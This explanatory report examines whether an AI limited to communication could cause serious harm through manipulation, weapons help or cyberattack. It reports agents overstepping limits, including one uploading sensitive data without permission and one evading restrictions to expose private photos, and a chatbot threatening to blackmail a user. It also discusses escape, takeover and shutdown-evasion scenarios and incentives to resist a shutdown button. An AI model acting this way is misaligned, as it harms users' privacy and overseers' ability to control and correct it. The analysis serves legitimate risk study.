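# Can an AI that only communicates cause serious harm? The arguments from manipulation, biological and chemical weapons, and cyberattack

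## What it means for an AI to communicate without physical control

A chatbot such as ChatGPT takes in text and gives back text. In its plain form it has no physical control, meaning direct command of machines that move or change things in the world, such as vehicles, weapons or power plants. Whether a system like that could do serious harm is an old question in the debate over AI safety. The argument that it could is based on the fact that people act on what they read and computers run the code they are given. The harms that come up most often are an AI talking people into damaging acts, helping somebody make a biological or chemical weapon, and writing software for breaking into computers. None of these requires the AI to have physical control.

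A common objection is that an AI has no body and so can't do much. Munkittrick (2011) developed this objection in *Why I'm Not Afraid of the Singularity*, an essay for the magazine Discover. (The "singularity" is a hypothetical moment when machines overtake human intelligence and change becomes too fast for humans to understand.) He questioned how a superintelligent AI would physically do the things it might do to humanity, such as removing the atmosphere. He argued that an AI on a closed computer network would stay there, and that one that spread to every other computer would still have no access to physical reality. It would need "some helping hands out in the world". Munkittrick also doubted that the AI could escape by tricking someone into letting it out. He argued that the scientists who built it are not fools, and that even if it deceived a few of them, they could not give it an economy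 that runs without human labour.

The objection that an AI can't cause serious harm just by communicating is partly right. Words cause damage only when a person or a machine acts on them, and people may refuse, lose interest, make mistakes or call the police. Anyone who argues that such an AI is dangerous therefore needs to explain who or what would carry out the harm.

The standard reply appears in *The Top Myths About Advanced AI*, an undated explainer from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on extreme risks from technology. On this view, a superhuman AI with the wrong goals "needs no robotic body, merely an internet connection", because it could get rich on financial markets and then pay or manipulate people who had no idea what they were working for. This only partly answers Munkittrick. It assumes an AI far cleverer than any person, so it settles little about weaker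 systems. It also assumes an internet connection, which his closed network takes away.

Both sides of that exchange also imagine an AI acting on its own against everybody. In a simpler case, a person who already wants to do harm asks an AI for help and does the physical work. Nobody has to trick that person into anything, so Munkittrick's doubts about gullible scientists don't apply.

### Language models and agents

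A language model is an AI that has learned from large amounts of text and responds to text with text, including computer code. Developers run an enormous number of examples through a network of simple calculating units, and when the output is wrong, an algorithm, not a programmer, slightly adjusts the strengths of the connections between the units. After weeks or months, the network can continue almost any passage plausibly, and further training teaches it to answer questions and follow instructions. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the model from the system around it. GPT-5 is a model, while ChatGPT is a system that joins several models to a chat window, content processing and web access. The same model can therefore be limited to a chat window in one product and have access to a customer's bank account in another.

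An agent is a language model set up to take many steps by itself with tools such as a browser, a command line or an email account. Ordinary software scans the model's output for requests in an agreed form, such as to open a page or run a command. The software carries out each request and adds the result to the model's input as text. The model then produces the next request, and the loop continues until the task is finished or an error stops it.

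The model inside an agent still only writes, but a program carries out some of what it writes without a person reading it first.

### Three degrees of reach

That suggests sorting AI systems by what becomes of their text:

1. A person reads it and may act on it. This covers advice, arguments, instructions, a love letter.
2. A computer runs it. Here the text is code, and its effects depend on what that computer can get at.
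3. It goes out through accounts and tools, as messages to other people, payments and orders.

If only a person reads an AI's output, it affects the world only if that person decides to act on it, and they can decide not to. Code removes some of these chances to stop, because a computer executes commands without evaluating whether they are a good idea, though somebody may have read the code first or limited what it can access. With accounts and tools, an AI can also reach people who never chose to talk to one and may not know they are doing so.

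An AI's capability doesn't determine what it can act on directly. Even a mediocre model can lose someone's money if it controls a payment account, whereas a brilliant model limited to a chat window must first persuade someone to act. Bengio and colleagues make a similar distinction in asking what would let an AI system escape human control. They consider its access, meaning the channels through which it can affect the world, and its permissions, such as authority to run code, start financial transactions or open accounts online. They also consider how critical the surrounding systems are, since a failure in a power grid does more harm than one in a shop's help desk.

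The original question concerned text that a person reads. In both Munkittrick's sealed network and the trick he refused to believe in, the AI can get out only by talking to its keepers. Companies have since given AI other ways to act. On 8 September 2026 Meta launched Muse, an agent that can send emails, book travel and sell a car for its user. *Meta launches AI agent that can access other apps to send emails* (Paul, 2026) reports that Muse connects to whichever apps the user allows, including email, payment, health and shopping apps. It runs on its own virtual machine (a simulated personal computer in a data centre), so it keeps working when the user is away. *Meta introduces Muse, a personal AI agent that can send emails* (Revell, 2026) reports that it can also lower a bill. Muse has all three degrees of reach, since its user reads its answers, its commands run on a computer, and it sends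 messages and money to strangers.

Muse's aim is not unusual. Two months earlier, OpenAI had begun rolling out its own agent for jobs more complex than an ordinary chat request (PYMNTS, *OpenAI Launches ChatGPT Agent That Executes Complex Workflows*, 2026).

These systems have wide reach but do not always work well. In internal posts that Paul describes, Meta staff praised Muse for arranging a honeymoon but complained that it gave up watching for tickets after about 15 minutes and uploaded sensitive information without permission. When someone asked an agent to identify the toys in photographs of a child's birthday party, it got round its restrictions and exposed a person's private pictures. These reports show an agent doing a small harm that nobody had asked for, which is a difficulty for a sceptic who reads them as evidence that agents are too clumsy to be dangerous.

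Muse also connects to smart home devices, which blurs the line between communication and physical control. An agent that can operate a lock or a heater over the internet has a little physical control. How much it has depends on which devices owners connect, and they keep connecting more.

Whether text that a person merely reads is enough to cause serious harm still matters for choosing a remedy. If it is, taking away an agent's tools will not make the agent safe. If it isn't, restricting the agent's access and permissions looks like a good part of the solution.

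### Misuse and misalignment

Misuse is harm that a person intends and an AI helps with. Voice-clone fraud is a well-documented example. A criminal uses an AI tool to imitate the voice of a company executive or a relative, then phones the victim and asks for money. Bengio and colleagues cite executives who authorised transfers of millions to such impostors. The AI only communicates, though in sound instead of writing, and a person with access to the bank account transfers the money.

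An AI is misaligned when it pursues aims that its developers and users did not intend. A machine doesn't have to be conscious to have aims in this sense. The Future of Life Institute gives the example of a heat-seeking missile, whose behavior is most simply described as aiming to hit its target. Bengio and colleagues describe an experiment that shows how an unintended aim can arise. Researchers trained an agent in a game to collect a coin that always lay in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. Until then, nobody could tell which aim the agent had learned, because training had rewarded "get the coin" and "go to that spot" equally.

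In a better-known case, which involved only text, an early version of a leading chatbot wrote to a user, "I can blackmail you, I can threaten you, I can hack you". Bengio and colleagues count this as misalignment because nobody intended the output, and they leave open whether it foreshadows anything worse. It is a doubtful example under the stricter definition, because a threatening sentence is weak evidence of a steady aim to threaten. The coin experiment is trivial but a clearer example.

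Misuse and misalignment call for different defences. To prevent misuse, a developer wants the AI to refuse some of its users. Misalignment is a problem with the AI's own behaviour, so it can cause harm even when the user means well.

More than 100 experts, including nominees of over 30 countries and international organisations, contributed to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. It sorts the risks of general-purpose AI (systems that can do many kinds of task, such as language models) into three groups. Malicious use covers fraud and other crime, manipulation, cyberattacks, and biological and chemical weapons. Malfunctions cover unreliable systems and "loss of control", in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining it is extremely costly or impossible. Systemic risks come from wide adoption and include effects on jobs and on people's capacity to think and choose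 for themselves.

All three routes to harm that concern a merely communicating AI thus fall under malicious use. The fit isn't perfect. Bengio and colleagues warn that risks may cut across their categories, and persuasion does: their section on manipulation also takes in effects that no one planned, like psychological dependence on AI companions, and they list the ability to persuade among the capabilities that could help a system escape control. They add that a risk's inclusion does not make it likely or severe. (The European Union's AI Act uses "systemic risk" in another sense, for large-scale harm from general-purpose models, so the same phrase can mean job losses in one document and something much more like a weapon in another.)

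Whether an AI has a body makes no difference in this scheme. In the same volume, Bengio and colleagues reported, using evidence from before December 2025, that most experts thought general-purpose AI could not yet do useful work with robots, such as housework. They nevertheless devoted four sections to malicious use.

### Threat models and marginal risk

A threat model goes beyond the claim that an AI "could help terrorists" by stating who would cause the harm, by what steps, and what stands in the way. *A polycrisis threat model for AI* (Bales, 2025) sketches one for biological weapons. In it, a group that could not develop such a weapon on its own uses a language model as an adviser to make up for its missing expertise. The group then uses the weapon, or the biological agent leaks by accident. The remaining obstacles are everything advice can't supply, and Bengio and colleagues call it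 difficult to assess how far material barriers still hold such groups back.

Laying out the steps this way gives critics specific claims to challenge, since the argument fails if any necessary step does. It also shows what the author assumes. Bales notes that a threat model may argue for its picture of the future or just assume it, and he openly assumes that AI will become much more capable. He compares the exercise to NASA studying how a mission might fail. Engineers who do that are not predicting the failure, and a threat model alone does not establish how likely the disaster is.

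Marginal risk is the risk a technology adds to what people could already do without it. Suppose a gang defrauds 100 people a year with emails it writes itself, and 130 a year once a language model writes them. The marginal harm is the 30 additional victims, even though a headline could truthfully say that the gang used AI to defraud all 130. When researchers make the same comparison for one person on one task, they call the result "uplift".

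A model's marginal risk depends on the baseline. Bengio and colleagues define it in their glossary relative to both existing technologies and existing models. Each new model may add very little risk compared with the one before, but these small increases can add up to a large change from the world before language models. A developer who finds little marginal risk in this year's release and a critic alarmed by the past five years may therefore both be right.

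### From harm to catastrophe

People who argue about whether AI is "dangerous" may also have different harms in mind, from fraud to extinction. Serious harm affects many people, or an institution that many people rely on. A retired couple who send their savings to a cloned voice may be ruined, but the harm is limited to them. In 2017 the malicious program WannaCry spread through computers around the world and cost the United Kingdom's National Health Service £92 million, according to the official figure that Bales quotes. Its makers were human and had no physical control over any hospital. WannaCry is towards the lower end of serious harm, well below a chemical attack that killed hundreds.

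Catastrophe is damage to whole societies, on the scale of the worst pandemics or a nuclear war. Bales uses the word more narrowly, to mean existential catastrophe, which the philosopher Toby Ord defines as "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential". This covers extinction, a collapse from which civilisation never recovers, and a permanent dystopian dictatorship. A pandemic that killed 50 million people would be a catastrophe in the ordinary sense but might not meet Bales's definition.

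Critics differ on how much harm they concede such an AI could do. Munkittrick allowed that a rogue AI might wreck communications networks but thought this hardly worth worrying about, since it could do so little outside a computer. Given the damage WannaCry did, this looks like a large concession. The security technologist Bruce Schneier concedes much more. In *On the Catastrophic Risk of AI* (2023), he denied that AI threatens human extinction but compared the risk to pandemics and nuclear war, calling it "a risk worth taking seriously, but not something to panic over". He grants nearly everything that an argument about serious harm needs, though people sometimes count him among the sceptics.

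Specialists disagree most about the last step. Bengio and colleagues report that some find it plausible that loss of control could end in human extinction, while others reply that AI systems will never develop the necessary capabilities or that monitoring would catch them in time. Both groups can accept that a cloned voice can be used to empty a bank account, but such fraud does little to show that extinction is a plausible outcome.

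## The argument, premise by premise

Written out in full, the argument that an AI without physical control can do serious harm has five premises:

1. People and computers act on text.
2. What holds back some grave harms is a lack of knowledge, skill, labour or willing helpers, not a lack of machines.
3. Advanced AI can supply what is lacking.
4. Someone, or the AI itself, will seek the harm.
5. Existing defences will not stop enough of it.

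If all five premises hold for the same harm, then an AI that only communicates can help to cause that harm, and given enough time it probably will. Someone who defended premise 2 with a plague, premise 3 with computer code and premise 4 with telephone fraud would not have shown that an AI can help to cause a plague. A model's skill at programming is weak evidence that it would be useful in a laboratory, and people who commit fraud don't usually want to cause an epidemic.

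A critic only has to show that one premise is false, but a premise that is false for one harm may be true for another.

### Hard cases for premise 1

*Memetic Judo #2*, an essay about answering people who don't fear an AI without a body, repeats Karl von Wendt's argument that if such an AI could not change the world much, then neither could a human dictator, who can't invade a country on his own. The comparison shows that starting a war doesn't require physical strength. It is less useful for explaining how an AI would get soldiers. They obey a dictator out of habit, for pay, and for fear of what happens to deserters, but would ignore the same order if a stranger emailed it to them.

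Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, observes in his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology* that today's autocracies need people to carry out their orders, and that people often balk at the worst ones. He fears that machines will replace those people and so remove this limit on a dictator's power. An AI that only communicates leaves the limit in place, because a person still has to carry out the act and may refuse.

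A telephone fraudster is a better comparison. He has no force or authority of his own, so he impersonates someone who does. In *The Coming AI Hackers*, Schneier (2021) describes an email that appears to come from a chief executive and asks someone in the finance department for a wire transfer, and he notes that a voice can work even better. The victim acts on words alone. But the fraudster is asking a clerk to do something the clerk does every week, and he would fail if he asked the clerk to set the building on fire.

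Experiments can partly show how far people will follow bad instructions. Schneier cites one, published by the Georgia Institute of Technology in 2016, in which a robot gave people deliberately poor guidance through a building. In a simulated emergency soon afterwards, all 26 participants still followed it, and most did so even when it pointed to a dark room with no clear exit. The robot had a body, though not a humanlike one, and its role was to give directions. The result is less alarming than it sounds, because people taking part in a university experiment have fairly good reason to think that nobody will let them come to harm.

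Text can influence people without deceiving or commanding them. Schneier's example is a program that predicts whether a convicted person will reoffend. It only makes recommendations to a judge, so it has no "physical agency", his term for roughly what this report calls physical control. A thermostat has a little physical agency because it turns a furnace on and off. But a wrong prediction could keep someone in prison for years, which is far worse than the cold evening a faulty thermostat might cause. Physical control is therefore a poor guide to how much harm a system can do.

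A chemistry textbook and a pocket calculator pose a different problem, because premise 1 is true of both and hardly anybody fears either. People act on what a textbook teaches, and some of it might help a poisoner. Engineers act on a calculator's figures, and a wrong one could bring down a bridge. Premise 1 is therefore true, but it is also true of nearly anything with a page or a display. It answers Munkittrick's complaint that an AI has no hands, but establishes little else. Whether a language model is more dangerous than a textbook depends on whether it gives someone who intends harm something the textbook can't.

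Computers are a simpler case than people. Schneier describes how the Chinese military broke into Equifax, a credit-reporting company, in March 2017 through a flaw in its website for consumer complaints. Over four months, the intruders downloaded personal information about 147 million people without having to enter the building.

### What is scarce, and whether AI can supply it

Premise 2 is false for some weapons. Amodei quotes the computer scientist Bill Joy, who wrote in 2000 that building a nuclear weapon had required, at least for a time, both protected information and raw materials that were effectively unavailable. A chatbot might explain the physics to a would-be bomb-maker, but he would still lack the materials. Joy worried that newer technologies, including genetics, would need neither large facilities nor rare materials, which would leave knowledge as the main barrier. Whether that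 is true of biology is one of the main disputes about the biological route.

Email fraud fits the premise much better. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of spear phishing, which means tricking one chosen person with a message written for them. The attacker has to pick a worthwhile target, find out who their friends and colleagues are, and write a message that one of them might plausibly have sent. This takes skill and time, so criminals have to choose between sending a crude message to millions of people and fooling very few, or sending a good one to a handful. They already have computers but lack labour, and writing tailored messages is work that a language model does well.

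Brundage and colleagues explain why this matters with two definitions. An AI system is "efficient" if, once trained, it does a task faster or more cheaply than a person could. It is "scalable" if more computing power, or more copies of the system, would let it do the task many more times. Efficiency makes an attack affordable for more people, and scalability lets those who could already afford it attack far more often. When each attempt costs almost nothing, attackers also have reason to target people who previously weren't worth the effort.

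Schneier makes a similar point about persuasion. He worries that AIs will persuade people "at computer speed and scale", though he doesn't think being persuaded by an AI is fundamentally more damaging than being persuaded by a person.

More help of the same quality is enough for some harms but useless for others. A gang that sends ten thousand decent fraudulent emails instead of a hundred will make more money. But a thousand mediocre virology advisers can't replace a good one, because a single mistake that none of them can spot may ruin the work. For a biological weapon, the premise therefore requires an AI that gives better help than the person could otherwise get.

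Amodei argues that it can do so because an AI can act as a teacher. He writes that his concern is "not merely fixed or static knowledge". He imagines an AI guiding a person of average ability through a long process over weeks or months and helping whenever something goes wrong, much as a technical support line helps a customer who knows nothing about computers. A textbook gives every reader the same pages, even one who has already made a mistake. This is a good reason to expect more from a model than from a book, but it isn't a measurement. The support-line comparison is also imperfect, because the customer can usually describe what is on the screen, while a beginner in a laboratory may not know which details matter.

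Willing helpers are the hardest thing on the list for an AI to supply. It can do desk work such as translating or programming itself, but for physical work such as driving a van, an AI that only communicates has to find a person and persuade them to help. The relevant experiments on persuasion mostly measure much milder changes of mind than this would require.

### Who would seek the harm, and what would stop them

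Most people capable of doing something terrible seem not to want to, and Amodei suggests that ability and motive may even be negatively correlated. Someone capable of releasing a plague probably has a doctorate in molecular biology, a promising career, a disciplined character and a lot to lose. There are exceptions. Theodore Kaczynski, a mathematician, sent bombs through the post and evaded the FBI for nearly 20 years, and the biodefence researcher Bruce Ivins seems to have been behind the anthrax attacks of 2001. Amodei fears that AI will break the correlation by giving an expert's ability to the "disturbed loner" who already has the motive.

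He also gives what he calls the best objection to his own view, which he says he has rarely seen anyone raise. Even if an AI could in principle help with an attack, violent people may not want to use it that way. A biological attack may infect the attacker, doesn't suit the military fantasies that many violent people have, and is hard to aim at anyone in particular. It might also take months of patient work, which most disturbed people could not sustain even with an AI guiding them.

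Amodei thinks this is flimsy protection. He argues that motives change, that ideological terrorists will put in time and effort (he cites the hijackers of 11 September 2001), and that a motive to kill as many people as possible "only has to materialize once". The example only partly supports him. The hijackers were patient, but they used their patience to learn to fly, and chose a method that needed no laboratory.

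AI might itself change how many people are willing to attack. Brundage and colleagues argue that handing a task to a machine makes the attacker more anonymous and puts more psychological distance between attacker and victim. They note that even military drone operators, who sit far from their targets but still watch them and fire, frequently develop post-traumatic stress. If distance makes killing easier to bear, more distance might make some people willing who otherwise would not be. The reasoning is plausible, but it concerns weapons that act for their owner, whereas a person following a chatbot's advice is no further from the victims than before.

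Writers leave premise 5 conditional more often than any other premise. Brundage and colleagues predict more numerous and more effective attacks "absent the development of adequate defenses", and say they have not resolved whether attackers or defenders would hold the long-term advantage. Amodei expects biological defence to lag, because a disease spreads by itself while vaccines and treatments have to be organised across whole populations. For cyberattacks, he sees at least some hope that defenders could keep up with attackers, or even get ahead of them, if they invest enough.

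Defences are also expensive, and nothing compels a company to keep paying for them. Anthropic runs classifiers, separate programs that detect and block output related to biological weapons, and Amodei puts their cost at close to 5% of the total cost of running some of its models. He worries that rivals could save money by dropping theirs. An attacker needs only one capable model without such a filter, so the most careful company's precautions are a poor measure of how well everyone is protected.

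Many useful defences would work against human attackers as well as AI. The computer scientist Peter Stone, one of the outside experts quoted on the 2018 report in the World Economic Forum's *3 ways AI could threaten our world*, said that turning every traffic signal in a city green today would also cause a disaster. He suggested stronger security, backup capacity and less centralised control.

### How the argument changed

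The oldest versions of the argument were about self-improving AI rather than criminals. *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline* (Burden, 2023) traces the idea of runaway self-improvement to the mathematician I. J. Good, who suggested in 1965 that a machine cleverer than any person could design a still cleverer one, setting off an "intelligence explosion". In 2000 Eliezer Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, which hoped to build a safe machine of this kind. He thought the first AI to improve itself beyond the human level would by default have, at least potentially, "nearly absolute physical power over our world". He inferred this from how fast the AI could improve itself, which leaves open who would do the physical work. Yudkowsky has since said that he considers most of what he wrote before 2002 obsolete.

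In 2002 Yudkowsky twice played a confined AI that tried, by text alone, to persuade another person to release it. He kept the conversations secret, and his policy was to play only against people who said they couldn't imagine being persuaded, so the games are weak evidence. He calls the results "strictly anecdotal".

He returned to the idea in *That Alien Message*, a 2008 parable in which humanity lives inside a computer that belongs to much slower and duller aliens. Humanity outwits them by sending messages and by paying and misleading one of the aliens. The story conveys well what a large advantage in speed would mean, but it can't show that the deception would work, because the author decides how gullible the aliens are.

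By 2010 the institute no longer based its argument on malice. In *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues (2010) argued that indifference was the more plausible danger, because human survival requires scarce resources, such as energy, for which an AI might have other uses. But the superintelligent AIs in their account have access to "pervasive data networks and autonomous robotics", so they can do more than communicate.

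*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, which came out of a workshop at Oxford in February 2017, shifted the question to how people or organisations might deliberately use AI against others. The report, which had 26 authors including Amodei, left out accidents and covered only technology that already existed, at least as an early demonstration, or was plausible within five years. This made the argument much easier to believe, though its conclusion was less dramatic. It didn't depend on an intelligence explosion, and premise 4 became almost trivial for fraud and hacking, since criminals plainly exist. Much of the report also concerns drones and other robots, which fall outside the case of an AI that only communicates. Its forecast about synthetic voices does fit that case, and it has held up well. Brundage and colleagues saw no obvious reason why synthetic voices could not become indistinguishable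 from real recordings, and criminals have since used cloned voices to extract millions from companies.

Schneier widens premise 1 instead. He defines a hack as something a system allows but its designers neither intended nor anticipated, and applies the word to anything with rules, including tax codes, banking regulations and the human brain. His tax example is the "Double Irish with a Dutch Sandwich", which helped American technology companies avoid tax legally by moving profits through subsidiaries in two countries. An AI that read the world's tax laws and listed thousands of such loopholes would have produced only text, but governments might lose a lot of money before they could amend the laws.

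Schneier's essay also shows that premise 4 is too narrow and should include harms that nobody seeks. Someone might instruct an AI to find loopholes, but an AI might also exploit one by accident while doing exactly what it was told. In one simulation he describes, a creature that was supposed to run to a distant line instead made itself very tall and fell across it. He thinks accidental hacking is more dangerous than the deliberate kind because people might never find out that it had happened. The change to the premise matters little for biological and chemical weapons, since it is hard to see how an AI could talk a person through making one by mistake.

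### Rare attempts and many users

Amodei says he would bet against biological attacks happening as soon as they become widely possible. But he argues, in a passage highlighted by Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), that the risk becomes serious when "added up across millions of people and a few years of time". The invented numbers below illustrate the multiplication behind this claim.

Suppose 100 million people use an AI, and each year 1 in 10 million of them attempts a catastrophic attack. Suppose that 1 attempt in 1,000 succeeds. Then:

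successes per year = users × chance that a user makes an attempt × chance that an attempt succeeds

= 100,000,000 × 1/10,000,000 × 1/1,000 = 0.01

If attackers make ten attempts a year and succeed once a century on average, a better model that makes each attempt four times as likely to succeed would raise the rate to one success every 25 years. Any given attempt would still have only a 1 in 250 chance of success.

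At an average rate of one attack a century, the first could come at any time. If attacks occur independently at a steady rate of r per year, the chance of at least one within t years is 1 − e^(−rt), where e is about 2.718. Over ten years, the chance is roughly 10% at the lower rate and 33% at the higher one.

An average chance of success can hide large differences between attackers. Suppose that nine of the ten attackers each year have no chance and the tenth, an expert, has a chance of 1 in 100. The average is still 1 in 1,000, and there is still one success a century. Now suppose an AI doesn't help the expert but brings the other nine up to the expert's level. Each of the ten now has a chance of 1 in 100, so there is one success a decade. This example puts numbers on Amodei's point about the disturbed loner, and it shows why a test that measured only how much a model helps experts could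 miss most of the danger.

By the same arithmetic, a safeguard that stops three in four attempts would cancel the fourfold rise and return the rate to one success a century. "Enough" in premise 5 can therefore mean that a defence leaves people no worse off than before the better model arrived, even if it is far from perfect.

The results depend entirely on the inputs. If only one user in a billion makes an attempt each year, the first calculation gives one success every 10,000 years, and the fourfold rise makes that one every 2,500. Nobody has good figures for how many people would try. There is slightly more evidence on the chance of success, since Amodei reports that Anthropic's measurements in mid-2025 suggested its models might already be doubling or tripling it in several relevant areas. A fourfold rise is therefore not a far-fetched assumption, although doing better on a test task is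 very different from carrying out an attack. The calculation also treats attackers as independent, but after one success others may copy it, and governments would tighten their defences.

The better model's marginal risk, in any case, is only the rise: three extra successes a century.

### An AI with aims of its own

In the other version of the argument, the AI itself seeks the harm. It has the knowledge and can do the desk work, but it can't do the physical work, so it gets people to do that by persuading, paying or deceiving them.

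Holden Karnofsky makes this version of the argument in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, a post on his blog Cold Takes, without assuming that the AI is a superhuman genius. He supposes that around 2036 a company builds one system that can do more or less anything a person working remotely from a computer can do. Training such a system takes far more computing power than running it, so he estimates that the company could use the same computers to run several hundred million copies for about a year each. That is over a thousand times the staff of Google, and something like 5–10% of the world's working-age population. Karnofsky asks the reader to imagine a huge and growing number of highly skilled humans on another planet trying to bring down civilisation using only the internet. He thinks most people would worry about them, and should worry about the AIs for the same reason.

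The analogy is good but assumes a lot. Karnofsky openly assumes that, "for some weird reason", the AIs want to overthrow humanity and will coordinate with each other to do it. Several hundred million copies would not be an enemy population if they disagreed with one another or mostly did the work they were assigned. His list of what AIs without bodies might do also includes remotely operating robots and military equipment.

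Amodei does something similar. He calls the AI's lack of a physical body "the best possible counterargument" to the idea that AI could take over the world. His first answer is that it could take control of existing robots such as self-driving cars, or build new ones, which would give it physical control. Only his second answer is about communication. He argues that people already do a great deal on behalf of others they have never met. People do work for clients abroad whom they have never met, but those clients mostly want ordinary things, and people trust the contracts, banks and courts behind them.

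In the *Transcript* of a question session with Yudkowsky, a listener to the podcast Bankless raises the argument's weak point, which is that an AI would need someone to act for it in the physical world. The listener notes that even in Yudkowsky's own doomsday story the AI relied on humans, and calls this "a pretty huge hole". Yudkowsky begins his answer by describing an alien civilisation of a billion John von Neumanns (the great twentieth-century mathematician) who think at 10,000 times human speed and start out connected to the internet. If an AI were like that, it would be rash to assume that it couldn't find people to act for it. But this answer gives no reason to be persuaded to anyone who doubts that an AI will be like that.

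Amodei finds it plausible that such an AI could have hostile aims, but he rejects the claim that training will inevitably make AI seek power. He says that people who make this claim mistake "a vague conceptual argument" for proof. His own argument is that AI models already behave in strange ways that nobody intended, that some of this behaviour is likely to be persistent and coherent, and that some fraction of that could be destructive. For instance, an AI might take an idea about morality to a monstrous extreme, or conclude that it is playing a video game in which the goal is to beat everyone else.

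A blogger on the economics site Econlib (2016), replying to Yudkowsky, found it plausible that some AIs would be "dangerously un-nice", but only because many governments would make them so on purpose. He thought this no more frightening than the un-nice governments that already exist, which is not very reassuring given what such governments have done. If he is right, an AI's own aims may matter less than those of its owner.

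Yudkowsky and Nate Soares later made the fullest case for this version in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. A review on the legal site Lawfare concluded that the book's central thesis remains unproven, and listed whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity among the questions the book leaves open. That doubt is fair when the claimed harm is extinction, but lesser harms require much less. A single AI agent could do some damage by lying to one contractor, without help from many copies of itself.

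### Whether people could switch it off

*Un-unpluggability* recounts a discussion about AI at the invitation of Britain's Foreign Office, where one of the officials' main questions was whether they could just unplug an AI that got too dangerous. Often this is possible, because a company that runs a chatbot on its own servers can shut it down the same day.

Shutting down a chatbot, though, tends to happen too late to prevent misuse. Someone who has already read its advice still has that advice after the shutdown, so the company would have to notice the conversation while it was happening. An open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, can't be shut down centrally because its developer can't recall the copies.

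The objection is stronger for an AI with its own aims. The Spectator argues that if a machine had to "trick, bribe, frighten or seduce us", that would show how vulnerable it was, since people could still shut it down. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that the AI could copy itself everywhere first. To do that, it would need access to its own files, a way out of the company's network, and other computers powerful enough to run it, all before anyone noticed. Karnofsky, on Cold Takes, grants that the threat of shutdown would make things harder for hostile AIs, but he doesn't find this very comforting because he expects a large population of them to find some way round it.

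*Un-unpluggability* describes six properties that make any system hard to shut down, whether or not it is cunning. The system may gain power too quickly for anyone to react, or too quietly for anyone to notice. It may have backups, be able to defend itself, or spread. People may also depend on it, as they depend on a bank that is "too big to fail". The writer expects dependence to cause trouble soonest, as much from emotional attachment to AI systems as from economic need. It requires no plotting by the AI. If millions of people rely on a system for work or company, some of them will fight to keep it, and it becomes unclear who the "we" are who would unplug it.

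There is also a theoretical reason to expect resistance, which Burden takes from a result by Soares and colleagues. The result concerns an AI that has a shutdown button and always chooses the action that scores highest on a fixed scale, called its utility. If shutdown scores lower than carrying on, the AI has a reason to stop people from pressing the button. If shutdown scores higher, it has a reason to make them press it, perhaps by behaving badly. Designers can try to set the scores so that the AI doesn't care either way, but it then has an incentive to take large risks and to force a shutdown in all but the best outcomes. However, the result applies to an idealised agent with a single fixed scale. Burden points out that humans are intelligent without obviously working like that, and Amodei says that present models inherit a wide range of humanlike motivations from their training text.

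Anyone who relies on the off switch must assume that someone will notice the danger in time, that this person has the authority to shut the AI down and will accept the consequences, and that every copy can be reached. The switch can fail if any one of these assumptions is false. The further claim that an AI would deliberately evade shutdown also assumes that it has a goal of staying on and is capable enough to do so while people try to stop it.

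### Dependence on people for power and hardware

*Memetic Judo #2* quotes a typical version of the other objection, that an AI would probably not turn against people as long as it depended on them to maintain its servers and power supply. Munkittrick similarly doubts that an AI could ever get hold of an economy that runs without human labour. Some people who expect AI to become far more intelligent than humans accept part of this objection. According to a summary of an interview by Luisa Rodriguez, the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo thinks that superintelligent AI will at some point be limited by its inability to affect the physical world directly. He expects it to respond by putting vast resources into robotics and creating a robot economy within months. If that took decades instead, people would have much longer to notice and react.

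The objection is strongest against the claim that an AI could cause human extinction, because an AI that killed everyone would soon lose its electricity unless it had robots to run the power stations. It is much weaker against claims of serious harm short of extinction. Dictators depend on farmers and electricians, but have still killed some of their subjects. An AI would likewise need only some people to cooperate, and in Karnofsky's scenario it recruits human allies to rent property and servers for it.

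Dependence also restrains an AI only if it cares about its own future and thinks far enough ahead to protect it, and only if the people who keep the machines running would find out what it was doing and agree to stop maintaining them. Anyone who dismisses this objection must assume either that robots will soon replace those workers or that the AI will be too reckless to care.

None of this applies to misuse, because a person who wants to release a disease does not need the chatbot to keep working after it has answered their last question.

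## Persuasion and manipulation: definitions and experiments

Researchers can partly test the premise that people act on text. Between late 2024 and late 2026, they put AI systems into conversation with roughly 100,000 people and measured how much the conversations persuaded them. Persuasion here means changing what someone believes or does by communicating with them. This includes both honest arguments and cruel tricks, so telling them apart requires further definitions.

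### Fair and unfair influence

Suppose a chatbot tries to get a man to sign a petition against a new runway. If it shows him noise measurements and explains what they mean for his street, it is using rational persuasion, because it gives him reasons and leaves him to weigh them. If it invents a medical study, it is deceiving him, because it causes him to believe something false. If it threatens to publish his private messages unless he signs, it is coercing him. Coercion leaves a person's judgement intact, so the man knows exactly why he signed, but it makes refusing so bad that no reasonable person could be expected to do it.

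Suppose the chatbot does none of this, but mentions every evening that a good father would have signed by now. Most people would call that manipulation, but philosophers have struggled to explain why. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, substantially revised March 2026) sorts most of their explanations into three families, which treat manipulation as bypassing reason, as trickery, or as pressure.

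Taken literally, "bypassing reason" would cover hypnosis and subliminal advertising, if they worked as well as films suggest, but almost nothing that people do to each other in ordinary life. A looser version defines manipulation as hidden influence. In *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019) apply this idea to the internet, defining online manipulation as using information technology "to covertly influence another person's decision-making" by exploiting weak points in how that person decides. But guilt trips and nagging also seem manipulative, and they are usually obvious. The man with the petition knows what the chatbot is pushing him to do. A defender of the hidden-influence view can answer that the man has not been manipulated and has merely given in to a bad reason, but that will sound odd to anyone who has been guilt-tripped.

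On the trickery view, a manipulator leads someone into a faulty state of mind. This may be a false belief or an emotion that the facts don't warrant, like the jealousy that Iago stirs up in Othello. Deception is then one kind of manipulation. On the pressure view, manipulation lies somewhere between rational persuasion and coercion, and a typical example is a friend who sulks until he gets his way. Neither view covers both examples, so some philosophers define manipulation as "trickery or pressure". That definition fits the cases but doesn't explain why one word covers both.

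For judging an AI, we can define manipulation more roughly as influence that bypasses or exploits a person's judgement instead of informing it. This definition covers Iago, the sulking friend and the remark about good fathers.

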